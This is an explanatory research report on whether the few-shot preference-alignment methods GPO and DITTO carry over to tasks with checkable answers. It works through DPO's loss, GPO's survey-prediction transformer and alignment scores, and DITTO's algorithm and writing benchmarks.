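# Whether few-shot preference-alignment methods such as GPO and DITTO work on tasks with checkable answers

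## The question and the terms it needs

Few-shot preference alignment methods adapt a large language model to the opinions or habits of a particular person or group using only a handful of examples, here between one and about twenty. Ordinary training on human preferences takes thousands of comparisons or more. In *AdaptAgent* (November 2024), a study of models that operate websites, Verma, Kaur and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether two of these methods, GPO and DITTO, "designed for subjective preference tuning", would "translate to more concrete predictive tasks like ours".

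Group Preference Optimization (GPO) comes from Zhao, Dang and Grover's *Group Preference Optimization* (2023). It trains a separate network to predict how a group of people will answer survey questions from a few of the group's other answers. Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization (DITTO) comes from *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), by Shaikh, Lam and colleagues. It fits a model to one person's writing by taking fewer than ten of that person's texts and training the model to favour them over its own attempts.

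Verma and colleagues raised the doubt in their review of earlier work, without running either method. They left the remark unchanged when the paper appeared in conference proceedings the following July (Verma and colleagues, 2025). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a long survey from Stanford (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), still describes DITTO's tests as "human-centric tasks like news writing, emails, and blog posts" and lists GPO among the ways to steer a model toward the preferences of a user or group. The survey shows what the methods are known for, but it gives each only a few lines, so it is weak evidence that nobody has tried them on anything else.

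### Learning from examples

A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model by training it further on new data. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes given example outputs more probable. The training program goes through each example one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.11 for nine tenths. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss.

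In-context learning adapts a model without changing its weights. The user places examples in the model's input, ahead of the new case, and the model continues the pattern. With only a handful of examples, this is usually called few-shot prompting. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. In-context adaptation disappears once the examples leave the input, while the changes from fine-tuning remain.

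The examples come in two forms. A demonstration is an example of the wanted output or action, written or performed by a person, such as an email the user sent or the clicks with which someone booked a flight, together with what was on the screen at each click. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. Unlike a demonstration, a pair shows which mistakes to avoid, but its better output may still be poor. DITTO's main idea is to create pairs from demonstrations, using the person's text as the better output and the model's own as the worse.

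Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", makes up for a shortage of examples on a new task by training the model on many small, similar tasks, such as many websites or survey populations. In each round, the training program picks one task, lets the model adapt to a few of its examples, measures the error on other examples from that task, and changes the weights so that the next adaptation will go better. The model then needs only a few examples from a new website or population, but someone must first supply data for all the training tasks.

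The adaptation inside each round can be a brief fine-tuning, as in one of Verma and colleagues' models, or it can happen in context, as in GPO. Verma and colleagues wrongly describe GPO as updating the language model's parameters, but Zhao and colleagues train a separate network and leave the base model unchanged.

### Direct preference optimization

DITTO does most of its training with direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023). The older method of training on preference pairs had two stages. Developers first trained a reward model, a second network whose scores agree with people's choices. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and learns from their scores, to push the language model toward high-scoring outputs. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the reference model, a fixed copy of the language model usually made after SFT.

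DPO removes the reward model with some algebra. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an output and $r(x,y)$ for its reward. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to $y$ after that prompt, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it, so that a ratio of 2 means that training has doubled the output's probability. For the best possible model under the drift penalty, marked with a star, the ratio has a known form:

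$$\rho^*(y) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. An output's reward therefore depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model does. Calculating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, but it is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

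Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about choices. It puts the chance that a person prefers one output to another at $\sigma$ of the difference in reward, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The loss for one pair, with $y_w$ the better output and $y_l$ the worse, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\bigr)$$

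and training minimises its average over all pairs.

In an invented example, the prompt asks for a one-line email to move a meeting. The better output is the user's own curt sentence, with probability 0.02 under the reference model, and the worse is a stiffly polite one, with probability 0.08. (Real outputs have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Let $\beta$ be 0.5. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training then brings both sentences to 0.04. The better one's probability has doubled and the worse one's has halved, so the logarithms are 0.693 and −0.693. Their difference times $\beta$ is 0.693, $\sigma$ of that is two thirds, and the loss has dropped to 0.405. The two sentences are now equally likely, which is an improvement only because the worse one was four times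 as likely under the reference model.

Each pair's effect on the model's weights changes during training. It is scaled by a factor that is large when the model's implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order and small when they put it in the right order. In the example, this factor falls from one half to one third. When Rafailov and colleagues left it out, the model could degenerate.

DPO can reach the same loss while making the preferred sentence less likely. If the better sentence falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and the worse from 0.08 to 0.01, the difference between the logarithms is the same as before and the loss is again 0.405, but the model is now half as likely to produce the sentence the user wanted. The loss depends on the gap between the two outputs, not on where the lost probability goes. This may do little harm for an email, since many other curt sentences would please the same user.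 But if only one answer is correct, any probability it loses goes to wrong answers.

### Subjective and checkable

In stating its doubt, *AdaptAgent* contrasts subjective preferences with concrete prediction. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It calls a task verifiable when its correctness can be measured against a definitive ground truth, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective. This distinction is convenient for choosing a training signal, but it treats two independent properties as one. In this report, a task is subjective if its right answer depends on whose preference or opinion the task is about, and checkable if its answers can be scored against a recorded or provable fact.

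Predicting how a person will answer a survey question is a subjective task, because two people can answer differently without either being mistaken, but it is also checkable, because the person's answer is on file. Zhao and colleagues score GPO this way, by comparing the predicted distribution of a group's answers with the distribution in the survey data. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines subjective tasks as those with several plausible labels instead of one valid truth. It also lists measures for scoring models on these tasks, many of which are distances between a predicted and an actual distribution of human judgments. *Perspectivist* researchers in language keep each annotator's own label and try to predict it, whereas older datasets merged everyone's labels into one. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) continues this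 work.

Whether an email matches a user's style is subjective and hard to check. The user can judge it, but each new draft needs a new judgment, whereas a recorded survey answer can be used to score any number of predictions. Zhao and colleagues chose multiple-choice surveys partly for this reason, since judging open-ended writing often takes expensive human labels. Shaikh and colleagues wanted open-ended writing, so they needed judges. They asked GPT-4 which of two texts was closer to an author's real one, and in a separate study they asked the users themselves. They measured the results as a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the judge picks a given method's output.

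The question "Which button completes this booking?" has a checkable answer, and once the instruction fixes the flight and the date, that answer does not depend on who is asking. There may still be more than one right answer, because websites often offer several routes to the same booking. Whether a test accepts these alternatives depends on what it compares. In Mind2Web, one of the two collections of web tasks in *AdaptAgent*, a task counts as a success only if the model's whole sequence of steps matches the one a human recorded, so a reasonable alternative route counts as a failure. In the other, VisualWebArena, most tasks have no recorded path, and the test checks the state of the site afterwards.

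*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, generally recommends checking the final result of an attempt without prescribing the steps. The difficulty then lies in writing the checking program. *UI-Mate* (2026), on models that operate computers, requires every such program to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a finished reference state. It adds a separate round of repairs because a program can pass both tests and still implement the instruction incorrectly.

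Because these two properties are separate, the doubt is different for each method. GPO's predictions can already be checked against a record, but we can't assume it would work where the answer is not an opinion. DITTO's original tests have no such record. Shaikh and colleagues call their benchmarks "tasks with subjective preferences", and they measure success by whether a judge liked the result.

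### Two meanings of transfer

"Translate to" other tasks could refer to the method or to the tuned model. Transfer of the method means that the same training procedure, run again on data from a checkable task, beats simpler procedures there. Carry-over of the tuned model is the effect, good or bad, that tuning a model to someone's preferences has on its performance on a checkable task it wasn't tuned for. Verma and colleagues write of "approaches" and of tasks like their own, so they almost certainly meant the method. Carry-over matters to anyone who tunes an assistant to their own writing and also wants it to do arithmetic.

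A test of the method needs one base model, one small set of demonstrations from a checkable task, and at least three ways of using them: GPO or DITTO, few-shot prompting, and SFT. The experimenter then scores every method on the same unseen cases. For DITTO, SFT is a more informative baseline than prompting because DITTO itself begins with a short round of SFT, so any difference between the two reflects what DITTO's constructed comparisons add. With so few examples, the result can depend on which ones are drawn, so the experimenter should repeat the test with different draws.

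Ghosh and colleagues attribute the contradictory findings on fine-tuning and in-context learning to studies that gave the two methods models of different sizes or unequal numbers of examples, or that stopped fine-tuning after one pass through the data. Their remedy is to use the same data for both methods, the best settings for each, and a measure that means the same thing for both. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) had already held the model and the number of examples fixed.

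The phrase "the same few examples" needs care here, because GPO and DITTO both use more than those examples. GPO first trains on preference data from many other groups, which puts a method without those data at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues included one baseline that also trains on the other groups. DITTO needs no outside data, but it generates and trains on many samples of its own, so it uses more computation than SFT on the same demonstrations. Ghosh and colleagues equalize only the data. They concede that equalizing computation is difficult, because fine-tuning uses most of its computation during training, while in-context learning does so at inference.

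To test for carry-over, the experimenter tunes a model on one person's emails, gives it mathematics problems or web tasks with no further training, and compares its score with that of the same model before tuning. Any fine-tuning on a few emails might cause a drop, so to judge DITTO the experiment also needs a copy tuned by SFT on the same emails and another that has the emails in its prompt. The question barely arises for GPO, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged unless someone later uses GPO's predictions to retrain it.

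## Group Preference Optimization: predicting how a group answers survey questions

GPO learns from multiple-choice opinion polls. Zhao and colleagues took theirs from two datasets that other researchers had built to find out whose opinions language models reproduce. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans about guns, privacy, health and other topics, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, with 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey.

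Both teams found that naming a group in the prompt does not reliably make a model reproduce that group's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues prompted models to answer as members of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models' answers moved closer to the group's, but the models still matched some groups better than others. Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "Morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russian respondents chose it. GPO replaces the group's name with a sample of its recorded answers.

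### From survey answers to predictions

GPO first turns each answer option into a data point with an input and a score, so a question with four options becomes four data points. The base model processes the question together with one option and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. GPO averages these vectors to get the input, which is the embedding of that question-and-answer pair. The score is the share of the group that chose the option, so the four scores add up to one. All groups answered the same questions, so their inputs are the same and only their scores differ.

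The base model computes the embeddings once, and GPO stores them. The base model's weights stay fixed, and all the learning happens in the separate network, a small transformer (the type of network that language models also use) with six layers. Each round of its training has four steps:

1. The training program picks one training group at random, for instance people who live in the South.
2. It splits that group's data points at random into context points and target points. All the options of a question go to the same side. Otherwise the transformer could work out the last share by subtracting the others from one.
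3. It gives the transformer the context points with their scores, and the target points with a zero where the score should be.
4. It compares the predicted target scores with the true ones and adjusts the transformer's weights.

The number of context points varies from round to round, between 10 and 100 in the experiments, so the transformer gets practice with both small and large samples. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of point $i$, $y_i^g$ for group $g$'s score on it, $m$ for the number of context points and $n$ for the number of all points. Training looks for the transformer weights $\theta$ that maximise

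$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\bigl(y_i^g \mid x_{1:m},\, y_{1:m}^g,\, x_i\bigr)\right]$$

GPO trains the transformer to maximize the log-probability it assigns to the true target scores, averaged over random choices of group and context size. This objective treats the targets as independent of one another given the context. Zhao and colleagues also tried versions that modelled dependencies between targets and saw no noticeable improvement.

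GPO adapts the ordinary transformer to this kind of data with two changes, both taken from earlier models for numerical prediction. First, it removes position encodings, which language models use to track word order, because the order of a group's survey answers does not matter. Without them the transformer could not tell which score belongs to which embedding, so GPO joins each embedding and its score into a single token. Second, it uses a mask to limit which tokens each token can draw information from. Context tokens draw on one another, while target tokens draw on the context but not on other targets. As a result, shuffling the context does not change the predictions, and the prediction for one target question does not depend on the other target questions.

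Zhao and colleagues tested these choices by substituting a standard transformer, which uses position encodings and predicts targets one after another. The score fell from 0.80–0.82 to 0.77–0.78. The embedding method mattered more. Averaging over all tokens scored 0.946 on OpinionQA, compared with 0.903 for using only the last token's vector.

GPO needs no further training for a new group. The transformer takes in the few answers known for that group, predicts a score for each option of a new question, and rescales the scores to add up to one. Zhao and colleagues present GPO as a way of steering language models, but in their experiments they score the small transformer's predictions, and the language model itself doesn't answer the questions.

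### The alignment score

For OpinionQA, Zhao and colleagues use a score that Santurkar and colleagues had devised. For one question with $N$ ordered options it is

$$1 - \frac{W(P,\hat{P})}{N-1}$$

where $P$ is the group's true distribution, $\hat{P}$ is the prediction, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between them. This distance is the least work that turns one distribution into the other, if work means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. The most it can be is $N-1$, when all the probability has to go from one end to the other. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1, and the alignment score is its average over all questions.

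Suppose that 40% of a group choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth, and that the prediction is 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. To correct the prediction, 10% of the probability has to move three steps, from the last option to the first. $W$ is therefore 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.90. For a uniform guess of 25% per option, 15% has to move three steps and 5% has to move one, so $W$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.83. The uniform guess uses no knowledge of the group, yet a perfect prediction would score only 0.17 higher in this case.

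On this measure, a confident wrong answer lowers the score far more than a vague one, which helps in interpreting the scores of ordinary language models. In Santurkar and colleagues' results by income and political ideology, the best match for every group is ada, one of the smallest models they tested. The much larger text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it scored between 0.66 and 0.72.

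Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal", a prediction of "A fair amount" is closer than "Not at all", but many other measures would treat the two as equally wrong. For GlobalOpinionQA, where the options often have no natural order, Zhao and colleagues follow Durmus and colleagues in using one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the two distributions option by option. Scores from the two collections are therefore not on the same scale.

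### Results for groups and countries

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on the 22 US groups and 500 questions of the earlier prompting test, and on 14 countries and 2,554 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They used two base models: Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, and Llama2-13B-chat, a larger model trained on more than a million human preferences. They trained GPO on 40, 60 or 80% of the groups, then used it to predict the remaining groups' answers from 15 context examples with Alpaca and 20 with Llama2.

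GPO had the highest average score on both collections. On the US groups, it beat the next-best method, in-context fine-tuning, by 7.1% on average. In-context fine-tuning trains the language model itself to predict answers from examples in its prompt, and it is the only baseline that, like GPO, learns from the other groups. On the countries, GPO beat the second-best method by 8.4%, and in-context fine-tuning took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. SFT on each group's few examples beat prompting but scored well below GPO. Training a separate reward model for each group did worse than SFT, perhaps because the reward model overfitted to so few examples.

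Few-shot prompting did worse than giving the same model no examples. The prompt listed earlier questions with the percentage of the group that chose each option, then asked for a single option on a new question. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this format was unlike anything in the models' training data. The choice of models may also have contributed, since Alpaca and Llama2-chat are both instruction-tuned. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models are hard to steer with examples in the prompt, while models that have had only their initial training on text are a very strong baseline. Few-shot prompting of plain Llama models, which the GPO experiments do not include, might have closed some of the gap.

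Describing the group to GPO did not help either, so GPO has to infer everything about a group from the group's answers. In one test, Zhao and colleagues added an embedding of the group's description to every data point. The score dropped in all three splits, from 0.920 to 0.900, from 0.926 to 0.916 and from 0.946 to 0.926, although the middle difference is smaller than the variation between runs. They think this happened because the small transformer, unlike a language model, has no general knowledge about groups and so cannot use a description of an unfamiliar one.

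GPO can also use the other groups' answers. The survey questions are the same for all groups, and Zhao and colleagues don't describe holding any out of training. When GPO predicts what a new group thinks about climate change, it has probably already learned what the training groups think about it. The obvious baseline is therefore a very simple method that predicts the new group will answer each question like the average of the others, but the paper doesn't include it.

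One question gives a rough idea of how well this alternative might do. Zhao and colleagues print the full percentages for "how worried are you, if at all, about climate change?" in six groups: the true answers, GPO's predictions from 15 examples, and the two language models' answers when the prompt named the group. The alignment scores below are calculated from those percentages. The column "average of the other five" gives the score for predicting each group's answers by averaging the true answers of the other five.

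| Group | GPO | Alpaca, group named | Llama2, group named | Average of the other five | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Less than high school | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Hindu | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Jewish | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Liberal | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Asian | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
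| Mean | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

On this question, GPO is far ahead of the prompted models but barely ahead of the plain average. The authors picked the question as an illustration, and GPO's lead over the average could well be larger across all 500 questions. Still, it shows that a high alignment score can come mostly from knowing how people in general answer. The 15 examples improve the prediction further, clearly so for Hindus and for people who did not finish high school, but the published comparisons don't show by how much.

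Another problem is that the US groups overlap. They include men, women, Southerners, Republicans and Protestants, and one person can belong to several of these. A group not used in GPO's training therefore still consists largely of people whose answers were used. The country test avoids this problem because each person answers for only one country. In that test, fewer than ten context examples noticeably raised GPO's score for Nigeria, while few-shot prompting improved at first and then levelled off.

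A second team, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), reused the predictor on the country data in *PluralLLM*. Each country trained its own copy and sent only the resulting weights to a central server, which averaged them. Scores on unseen countries were about 4% higher than with GPO's original training, and training converged in 634 rounds instead of 1,180. The method evidently works when other researchers use it, but the data were still survey answers, and Srewa and colleagues note that its use for tasks such as summarization and translation "remains unexplored".

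### Predicting individuals

Zhao and colleagues also tested GPO on individuals. From each of the 15 surveys behind OpinionQA, they drew 100 participants and 30 of each participant's answers. They trained GPO on 40% of the participants and tested it on the other 60%. For each test participant, GPO received 12 answers as context and predicted the other 18. A person picks only one option per question, so there is no distribution to compare with, and they instead measured how often the option with the highest predicted score was the one the person had chosen.

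GPO was more accurate than the other methods across the 15 topics, though no method reached 70% accuracy. The comparison with SFT covers only one survey, on guns, because SFT needs a separate training run for every person.

GPO has already made checkable predictions, but only of answers that depend on who is asked. In the surveys, the context examples help because they show what kind of person or group is answering. Someone who has favored stricter gun laws in earlier answers, for example, will probably favor them in the next one. A mathematics problem has the same answer for everyone, and solved examples help little with a new problem unless the model can also do the mathematics.

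GPO could take such tasks as input. Each website would take the place of a group, and each data point could pair an instruction and a page with one of the page's buttons, scored 1 if the button is correct and 0 otherwise. But the way GPO uses embeddings would probably cause problems. Its transformer adds no knowledge of its own to the base model's embedding, so it could recognise the correct button only if the embedding already separated correct buttons from incorrect ones. GPO also averages the embedding over all tokens. The answer makes up a good part of the text in a short survey question, but a web page can run to thousands of tokens, so the embeddings of two buttons on the same page would be almost identical. On a new page, GPO would also lack the advantage it had in the surveys, where other groups had already answered the same questions.

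### Beyond multiple choice

Zhao and colleagues list the multiple-choice format as a limitation and call for tests on longer responses. They note that survey samples may not represent a whole group and that all their data are in English. They also warn that fitting a model to a group's preferences could make it less helpful or more harmful if the group's answers favor that. As a possible improvement, they suggest starting the small transformer from a pretrained language model, which would give it some of the general knowledge it lacks.

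Santurkar and colleagues had offered OpinionQA as a way to examine models and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", since matching a group's opinions more closely is not always desirable. They also left open whether agreement on multiple-choice questions would carry over to a model's open-ended writing.

Zhao and colleagues sketch how GPO could handle free-form text but did not test it. If people rate texts on a scale, such as 1 to 7, GPO would learn to predict the rating. The base model would then write several responses to a prompt, and the user would get the one with the highest predicted rating. If people only say which of two texts they prefer, each context example would hold both texts, and GPO would learn to predict the choice. It would then compare every pair of responses, which takes 45 comparisons for 10 responses, and return the one that won most often.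 In both versions, GPO cannot return a good answer unless the base model has already written one. To change what the model writes, developers would have to use GPO's predictions as rewards for reinforcement learning.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) have now taken that last step in *APPA*, again on surveys. They fine-tuned three small language models, of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, with rewards from their version of the GPO predictor. The models had to estimate how a population would divide over the answers to a survey question, and they earned more reward the closer they came to the division predicted for each group. The study is mainly about how to combine the rewards of groups that disagree, and its method raised the score of the worst-served group by up to 28% over simple averaging. But Srewa and colleagues use the predictor's output in place of the true survey answers, so a model can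 do well in this test by copying the predictor's mistakes.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested the pairwise version of GPO on free text in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They used it to predict which of two chatbot replies a particular user had preferred. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models, and PRISM, an international study of what people want from chatbots. Depending on the base model, GPO's accuracy was 53.9 to 58.1% on Chatbot Arena (margin of error about 4 points) and 55.3 to 56.5% on PRISM (about 1 point), compared with 50% for random guessing. Language models given no information about the user scored between 51.7 and 56.7%.

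These numbers are much weaker than the survey results, partly because of the test. Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five automatic judges strongly disagreed, which removed the easy cases. The median Chatbot Arena user had supplied seven pairs. Chatbot data also usually lacks a record of how other people judged the same two replies, because users write their own prompts. Without that record, GPO has to rely on the embeddings and the user's few examples, and its advantage shrinks to a few points.

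The method does better with more data per person. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of learning individual preferences over pairs of texts, using preferences from both human annotators and simulated users. It found that the meta-learning methods, including GPO, adapted better to new users. The methods were given 30 to 300 pairs for each new user, which is more than the handful of examples GPO used on surveys.

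Dong and colleagues also tested the personalized predictors on Reward Bench, a general test of picking the better of two responses. Some of its items concern reasoning and safety, where one response is better regardless of who is asking. Across the methods, learning personal preferences reduced performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%, and their summary lists GPO among the methods whose performance on Reward Bench fell. A predictor with this decline would be worse at picking out the correct answer when used to choose between a model's responses.

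## DITTO: fitting a model to one person's writing from a few samples

Unlike GPO, DITTO retrains the language model itself. Shaikh and colleagues designed it for people who would never label thousands of comparisons but could supply a few texts, such as old emails, chatbot drafts they have corrected, or examples they write for the purpose.

SFT on seven texts soon overfits, meaning the model memorizes those texts instead of learning what they have in common. Few-shot prompting leaves much of the polite, generic style that developers train into chat models. DITTO makes better use of the same texts by comparing them with hundreds of the model's own attempts.

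### The algorithm

The numbers below are the settings from Shaikh and colleagues' main benchmark, which used seven demonstrations per author.

1. **Brief SFT.** The training program fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations and stops when the loss is about 1.00. At that point, the model typically gives the person's actual next token a probability of about 37%, so it has picked up something of the style without knowing the texts by heart. A copy of this model becomes the reference model.
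2. **Sampling.** The current model writes ten texts for each demonstration's prompt, or 70 in all.
3. **Ranking.** DITTO places the demonstrations above the current model's samples, the current samples above those from the round before, and so on down to the samples from the first round.
4. **DPO.** The program draws pairs of texts from this ranking, always two texts for the same prompt, and takes ten training steps with the DPO loss. It then goes back to step 2.

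After four rounds, the model has written 280 texts and trained on roughly 960 pairs, all from seven demonstrations. This takes about 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for SFT alone. Training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model.

Each training step uses about 24 pairs. Of these, 70% are online pairs, in which the better text is a demonstration and the worse one is a sample from the current model. They target the model's current errors. Another 20% are replay pairs, which set a demonstration against a sample from an earlier round so that the model doesn't return to its earlier way of writing. The remaining 10% are intermodel pairs, which set a newer sample against an older one. They are the only pairs in which the better text isn't one of the seven demonstrations. Without them, training would lower the probability of everything except those seven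 texts, which encourages overfitting.

DITTO keeps the reference model fixed through all the rounds, which limits how much seven texts can change the trained model. If it replaced the reference model after every round, the drift penalty would reset to zero each time, and the trained model could move a little further in each round.

### What the ranking assumes

DITTO ranks each demonstration above the sample paired with it without checking that it is better. The method assumes that the person's own texts have at least as high an average reward as any model's outputs, where reward means how well a text suits that person. It also assumes that every round improves the model, so that newer samples are better on average than older ones. Even if both assumptions are true, some pairs will be in the wrong order, because a model with a lower average can still sometimes write a better text.

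DITTO assumes that the demonstrations are better than the model's own samples. For personal style, this is almost true by definition, because the author's own writing defines the style. On a task with one right answer, however, a sample can be as correct as the demonstration, and DITTO would still train the model away from it.

Shaikh and colleagues report that each round tended to improve the model in practice, but they don't guarantee it. In their tests, performance fell by 3.4% in the second round before it rose again. This matters little, because only the intermodel pairs depend on steady improvement.

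### When the model can exceed its demonstrator

SFT only imitates the demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can in some circumstances do better than the texts it learns from. Write $R(\pi)$ for the average reward of a model $\pi$'s outputs, and $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi')$ for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. It is zero only if the two are identical. Training aims for a high value of

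$$J(\pi) = R(\pi) - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

which is the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Let $\pi^*$ be the model with the highest possible value of $J$, and $\hat\pi$ the model that DITTO actually produces. The value of $J$ for any model falls short of the best one by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. Putting this into the definition of $J$ gives the average reward of DITTO's model:

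$$R(\hat\pi) = J(\pi^*) - \beta\,D(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\,D(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The model exceeds its demonstrator when this is greater than $R_E$, the average reward of the demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues write the condition as

$$J(\pi^*) - R_E > \beta\,D(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \beta\,D(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

It holds, for instance, if the best possible model still scores higher than the demonstrations after the drift penalty is subtracted, and training ends closer to that model than to the reference model.

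The proof is correct but gives little practical assurance, because its condition is the conclusion rearranged and nobody can check it without knowing the reward. The ranking also assumes that the person's writing already has the highest possible average reward. Under that assumption, a model can beat the demonstrations only if those particular texts fall below the person's usual standard. The result would mean more on a task where demonstrators make mistakes, because the model could learn to make fewer.

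### The writing benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors from two collections built for identifying who wrote a text. Ten were students from CMCC, which contains emails and blog posts on controversial topics such as legalizing marijuana. The other ten were journalists from CCAT, which contains news articles. Each author contributed 12 texts, seven for training and the rest for choosing settings and for the final test.

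The base model was Mistral 7B Instruct, a small chat model. GPT-4 compared pairs of the methods' outputs against the author's real text, with each pair shown in both orders because GPT-4 can favor whichever output comes first. The table gives each method's win rate, averaged over its opponents and over the ten authors in each collection. SPIN is an earlier method that also trains a model to prefer demonstrations over its own outputs.

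| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| Mistral, few-shot prompting | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, few-shot prompting | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral, SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Mistral, SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| Mistral, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

DITTO's average win rate over both collections is 77.1%, compared with 65.3% for SFT. These averages include easy wins over models that had no examples to learn from, so 77.1% is not DITTO's win rate against SFT alone. DITTO's lead was statistically significant against every other method except few-shot GPT-4 on the emails and blog posts.

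Much of DITTO's advantage over SFT came from its more consistent results across students. SFT's win rate ranged from 18% to 86%, while DITTO's stayed between 58% and 82%. SFT did better than DITTO for the student with the 86% rate, where DITTO reached 79%. Consistency is valuable to someone who has only seven texts and no easy way to tell whether the training worked.

### Which parts of the method matter

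Shaikh and colleagues then removed or changed parts of DITTO on the student texts, where the full method had a win rate of 70.1% in this comparison. Leaving out the intermodel pairs lowered the win rate to 68.1%, and leaving out the replay pairs lowered it to 63.6%. When the model wrote all its samples at the start instead of in every round, the win rate was 57.3%. Updating the reference model in each round, as SPIN does, caused the largest drop, to 45.8%, which Shaikh and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. With so few demonstrations, keeping the model close to a fixed reference apparently matters more than the exact mixture of pairs.

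More sampling helped up to a point. Using ten samples per demonstration instead of two raised the win rate by 21% in relative terms and made the results more even across authors. Four rounds gave a relative gain of 31.5% over one round, but performance declined beyond six. The benefit of extra demonstrations also shrank quickly. Compared with one demonstration, two raised performance by 5%, three by 11.9% and all seven by 15.4%.

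DITTO's lead over few-shot prompting also tended to be larger when an author's demonstrations resembled one another. The lead correlated moderately (0.42) with a language model's ratings of how cohesive each author's demonstrations were. Replacing DPO with another method of the same type made little difference.

The starting model mattered a great deal. Shaikh and colleagues suspected that a chat model's trained-in style might be holding back the simpler methods, so they also tried few-shot prompting and SFT on base Mistral, which had no instruction training. These versions won only 9.4% and 10.4% of comparisons against DITTO. Seven texts are too few to teach a model to follow instructions, though they can adjust the style of one that already does.

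### The user study

GPT-4 may favor text that resembles its own, so Shaikh and colleagues also asked people to judge outputs written in their own style. They recruited 16 participants on Twitter, many of them PhD students who knew how to prompt language models. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks and supplied two demonstrations for two of them. Most started from a GPT-4 draft, and their edits amounted to nearly half the text on average.

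The participants then compared outputs for their other two tasks without knowing which method had produced them. Each participant judged every pairing of the five methods on both tasks, so each method was in 128 comparisons. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5%, GPT-4 with few-shot prompting 51.6%, GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had written 46.9%, and GPT-4 with no examples 27.3%. DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant.

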